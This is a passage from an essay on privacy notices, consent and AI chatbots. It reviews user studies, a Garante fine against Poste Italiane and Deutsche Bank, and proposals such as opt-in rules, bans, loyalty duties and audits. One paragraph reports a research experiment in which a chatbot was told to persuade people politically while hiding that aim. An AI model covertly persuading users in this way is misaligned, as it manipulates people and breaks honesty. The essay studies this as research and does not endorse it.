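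Ten computer science students first used the chatbot without the panel and mostly concentrated on their tasks. When they used it with the panel a few days later, they became more aware of privacy, protected more of the information and used the training opt-out more. The study is small, and because everyone got the panel second, practice may explain part of the change.

A panel like this might flag Claire's name before her brother sends his question about her illness. It wouldn't flag her diagnosis, because the researchers deliberately excluded health details. Still, if he replaced her name, the notice would protect someone who never saw it, which hardly any privacy notice can do.

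*Disclose with Care* (2026) found a similar effect in a controlled experiment with a chatbot that interviewed people about using AI in job interviews. Participants could edit their answers afterwards. Those who had an AI tool to help made more protective edits but felt no more in control than the others.

It is unclear whether such effects last. *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026) suggests that a warning panel can gradually teach people about privacy, but people may also get used to the panel and dismiss it. Participants in *Understanding U.S. Users' Security and Privacy Transparency Needs for Consumer-Facing Generative AI* (2026) knew this problem well. When they sketched their own notices, they proposed both cards that open on a click and warnings at every launch.

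#### Labels and icons

Standard labels make information easier to find. In a 2010 experiment, Patrick Gage Kelley, Cranor and colleagues found that people answered questions faster and more accurately with a standardised privacy table, modelled on food labels, than with an ordinary policy. But a label helps only if the company's answers are accurate. Apple has required privacy labels in its App Store since December 2020, and a Washington Post columnist soon found that many of those he checked were false.

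A label must also tell people something they don't know. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults chat with a bot that argued for a political position. One group saw no label, another saw the EU's "AI-generated" label, and a third saw the label and the bot's instructions, which were to persuade them and hide that aim.

In the experiment, labelling the bot as AI made no meaningful difference to how much it changed people's opinions. Opinions shifted by about 13 points on a 100-point scale with or without the label, and by 6.3 points when people knew the bot's purpose. Of those who got only the label, 97.8% remembered it, but almost all participants had realised that they were talking to an AI anyway. Because the experiment was about persuasion, it doesn't show how people would protect their data. It suggests, though, that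 "We train AI on your chats" is more likely to influence them than "This service uses AI".

Two experiments on sharing data had different results. In *The Impact of Transparency in AI Systems on Users' Data-Sharing Intentions* (2025), Rosenberger, Kuhlemann and colleagues described either a transparent or an opaque AI system to 240 people and found no significant difference in their willingness to share data with it. In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026), people were much less likely to use AI personalisation when they faced a data leak of unknown likelihood. People may therefore respond more to information about the danger than to an explanation of how the system works. However, the second experiment used a label that revealed a system's security perfectly, which no real label can do.

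#### AI assistants that read the policy

AI summaries have produced some of the largest gains in understanding. In *Empowering Users in Digital Privacy Management through Interactive LLM-Based Agents* (2024), 100 people either read privacy policies themselves or questioned an AI assistant about them. Those with the assistant understood more, took 5.5 minutes on average instead of 15.8, and rated the mental effort at 3.5 out of 10 instead of 7.5. *Smart Privacy Policy Assistant* (2026) also reports better understanding, although people with its assistant took about as long as those without.

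Freiberger, Fleig and Buchmann (2025) built a browser assistant, described in *You don't need a university degree to comprehend data protection this way*. The 22 people who tried it became more aware of privacy but weren't sure whether to trust it. Such an assistant also can't report what a privacy policy leaves out, and Liu and colleagues found that chatbot policies leave out a good deal.

Freiberger (2026) goes further in *The Privacy Guardian Agent*, proposing that an AI agent make routine consent choices and pass risky or unclear ones to the user. This would save people a lot of clicking. However, people in Yan's experiment approved two thirds of the unrequested actions that their "ask" rules sent to them, so the user might be the weakest part of this arrangement.

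### Can a notice be both short and complete?

Hardly anyone will read or understand a notice that describes everything a company does with data, but a short, simple notice leaves out the details that matter. In 2011 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called this conflict the transparency paradox. For example, OpenAI would mislead people if it wrote, "We remove deleted chats within 30 days," without listing its exceptions.

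In October 2026 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, decided a case in which a company used the conflict as a defence. Poste Italiane, the Italian postal company, offers loans funded by Deutsche Bank, and a Poste employee applied for one unsuccessfully. *Italy fines Poste Italiane €48,000 over BancoPosta loan privacy notice* (Rijo, 2026) reports her complaint that the bank had entered her income and existing debts into a platform that other Poste staff could open.

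In their contract, the two companies had described each other as processors, meaning companies that handle data only on someone else's instructions, but the Garante found that both were controllers. Poste took the applications and chose a suitable loan, while the bank assessed the applicants and made the decision. Each should therefore have named the other as a recipient of the data, but Poste hadn't explained in its notice that applicants' data went to Deutsche Bank.

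Poste defended its short notice by citing "privacy fatigue", the weariness people feel when they face too much privacy information. The Garante rejected this argument. It agreed that notices should be brief, but said a company may not omit what people need to understand how it uses their data, according to the announcement quoted in Help Consumatori's *Prestiti BancoPosta, il Garante Privacy sanziona Poste Italiane* (2026). The Garante fined Poste €48,000 and Deutsche Bank €33,000.

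The Garante was right, because naming a bank takes only two words. Privacy fatigue is a good reason to move minor details to a second layer of the notice, but not to leave out the company that decides on the loan. Contestability's *Before a refused applicant can contest the grounds* (2026) also points out that an applicant who knows only about the intermediary would send her questions to a company that didn't make the decision. The Garante didn't find that AI had made the loan decision, but a company that uses AI has the same duty to name recipients.

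A complete notice wouldn't have kept the woman's income from her colleagues. By her account, the bank had already promised in its notice to tell Poste only the outcome of its credit check. The bank has since told its staff to enter less personal data in messages about loans, and that measure is the most likely to prevent a repeat.

### The case against notice and consent

The legal scholar Daniel Solove argued in 2013 that even a well-informed reader can't manage her own privacy. She deals with too many companies to judge each one. Much of the harm also comes from combining data that seemed harmless when she gave it away. She might enter her address in one app and her medication in another, without knowing that a third company will buy both. No single notice could warn her of this, because neither developer knows what the other has collected.

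In *Murky Consent* (2024), Solove concludes that most consent to data use is a fiction. He would keep consent, but have the law treat it as doubtful and give it only limited effect. A company could act on a click, but it would still have to be loyal to users, respect their reasonable expectations and avoid unreasonable risks. On this view, someone who clicked "accept" on a chatbot's new terms might have allowed training, but not every use the terms mention.

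In *The Pathologies of Digital Consent* (2019), Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog argue that consent works when people are asked for it rarely, can vividly picture the possible harm, and have good reason to take the decision seriously. Consent to surgery usually meets these conditions, but closing a pop-up to get back to a chatbot meets none of them. A company could come closer by asking users one separate question about training on their data, but the harm would still be hard to picture.

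In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that compulsory disclosure fails in general, for loans and medical treatment as well as for privacy. They say lawmakers favour it because it costs the state little and offends few people, so the duties pile up until nobody can read all the notices. They don't expect simpler texts to solve this. Ben-Shahar and Adam Chilton later tested the idea by showing Americans different privacy notices and then asking them intimate questions about sex. Neither simplified text nor a warning label changed what people understood or how much they revealed.

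The newer experiments give some reason to be more optimistic that people can understand notices, especially with AI assistants. They provide much less evidence against the objection that people who understand a notice still click "agree".

### Notices have other readers

Defenders of notices reply that it doesn't matter much if ordinary users never read them, as long as someone does. A few users who studied Zoom's terms in 2023 won a change for everyone. Regulators compare notices with what companies do, and competitors can too. In 2024 the EU Court of Justice ruled, in a dispute between two German pharmacists, that national law may let a company sue a competitor for breaking data protection rules.

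This reply is strong for famous companies but weaker for a small chatbot maker that no journalist follows. It also works only if the notice is specific enough for an expert to object to.

A notice also creates promises that a regulator can enforce. Without OkCupid's promise, the FTC would have had a much harder case. But American companies can avoid such enforcement by promising little, so the argument is strongest where the law also specifies what a notice must contain.

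Finally, a company has to find out how it uses data before it can describe that use. Peter Swire, a law professor who had worked on privacy in the Clinton administration, made this argument in 2002 about the notices American banks had to send customers. Customers found the notices nearly unreadable, but writing them made the banks examine where their data went. The argument seems plausible, though Poste and Deutsche Bank both wrote notices without correctly identifying their own roles.

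These replies justify a detailed notice for experts. Nissenbaum's paradox is less troubling if that notice doesn't also have to inform ordinary users, since a company can send them a short message about whatever would surprise them most. The replies don't justify treating a user's silence as agreement to everything in the detailed notice.

### Alternatives and their costs

#### Opt-in by default

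Under an opt-in rule, people who miss the notice keep their data out of training. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (2024) recommends opt-in for messaging services that want to train AI on users' data, with consent renewed periodically. Opt-in would have kept the data of most people affected by LinkedIn's or Google's training out of it, since most users don't change default settings.

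Opt-in would give developers much less data. The data might also come mainly from people who care little about privacy, so a model could work less well for everyone else. But opt-in protects people only if they can refuse and still use the service. The parents in Ma's experiment had to agree if they wanted the app, and about 97% did in the three designs that let them agree regardless of their quiz score. Opt-in also wouldn't help Claire, because her brother would be the one to answer.

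#### Bans on certain uses

A ban protects people even if they never hear about the practice. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that build or expand face recognition databases by untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet or security camera footage. Clearview's business closely fits this description, and a company can't avoid the ban by giving notice or getting consent.

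To ban a use of data, lawmakers have to define it in advance, and they may miss new harmful uses or include harmless ones. A broad ban on training with private photos, for example, could also stop a search function that users want. A ban also needs enforcement, and European regulators haven't managed to collect their fines from Clearview.

#### A duty of loyalty

Richards and Hartzog want companies to owe a duty of loyalty to people who trust them with data. Under this duty, a company couldn't use the data against those people's interests, even with their consent. OkCupid would probably have broken it when its executives passed members' photos to a company that OkCupid's founders had invested in, whatever the privacy notice had promised.

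The duty of loyalty is vague, however. A chatbot company couldn't easily tell whether training on chats is disloyal when the same users benefit from a better model. Lina Khan and David Pozen objected to a similar proposal in 2019, arguing that a company's directors already owe duties to its shareholders, whose profits may depend on exploiting users' data. The duty also requires a relationship with the company, so it would cover Claire's brother but probably not Claire or anyone whose posts a developer scrapes.

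#### Independent audit

An auditor with access to contracts, system logs and training data could find practices that no outsider can see. Such an auditor might have noticed that OkCupid had shared nearly three million photos without a contract. Audits could also show whether companies are keeping their promises to the Irish regulator.

Audits are expensive, especially for small companies, and the company being examined usually pays the auditor. A settlement with the FTC required Facebook to undergo outside privacy assessments. The accounting firm PwC judged Facebook's privacy controls effective for the two years to February 2017, although Facebook had known since late 2015 that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had improperly obtained users' data. To be worth the cost, an audit would have to test what happens to the data instead of relying on the company's description. Auditors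 would also need a standard to test against, which a specific privacy notice could provide.
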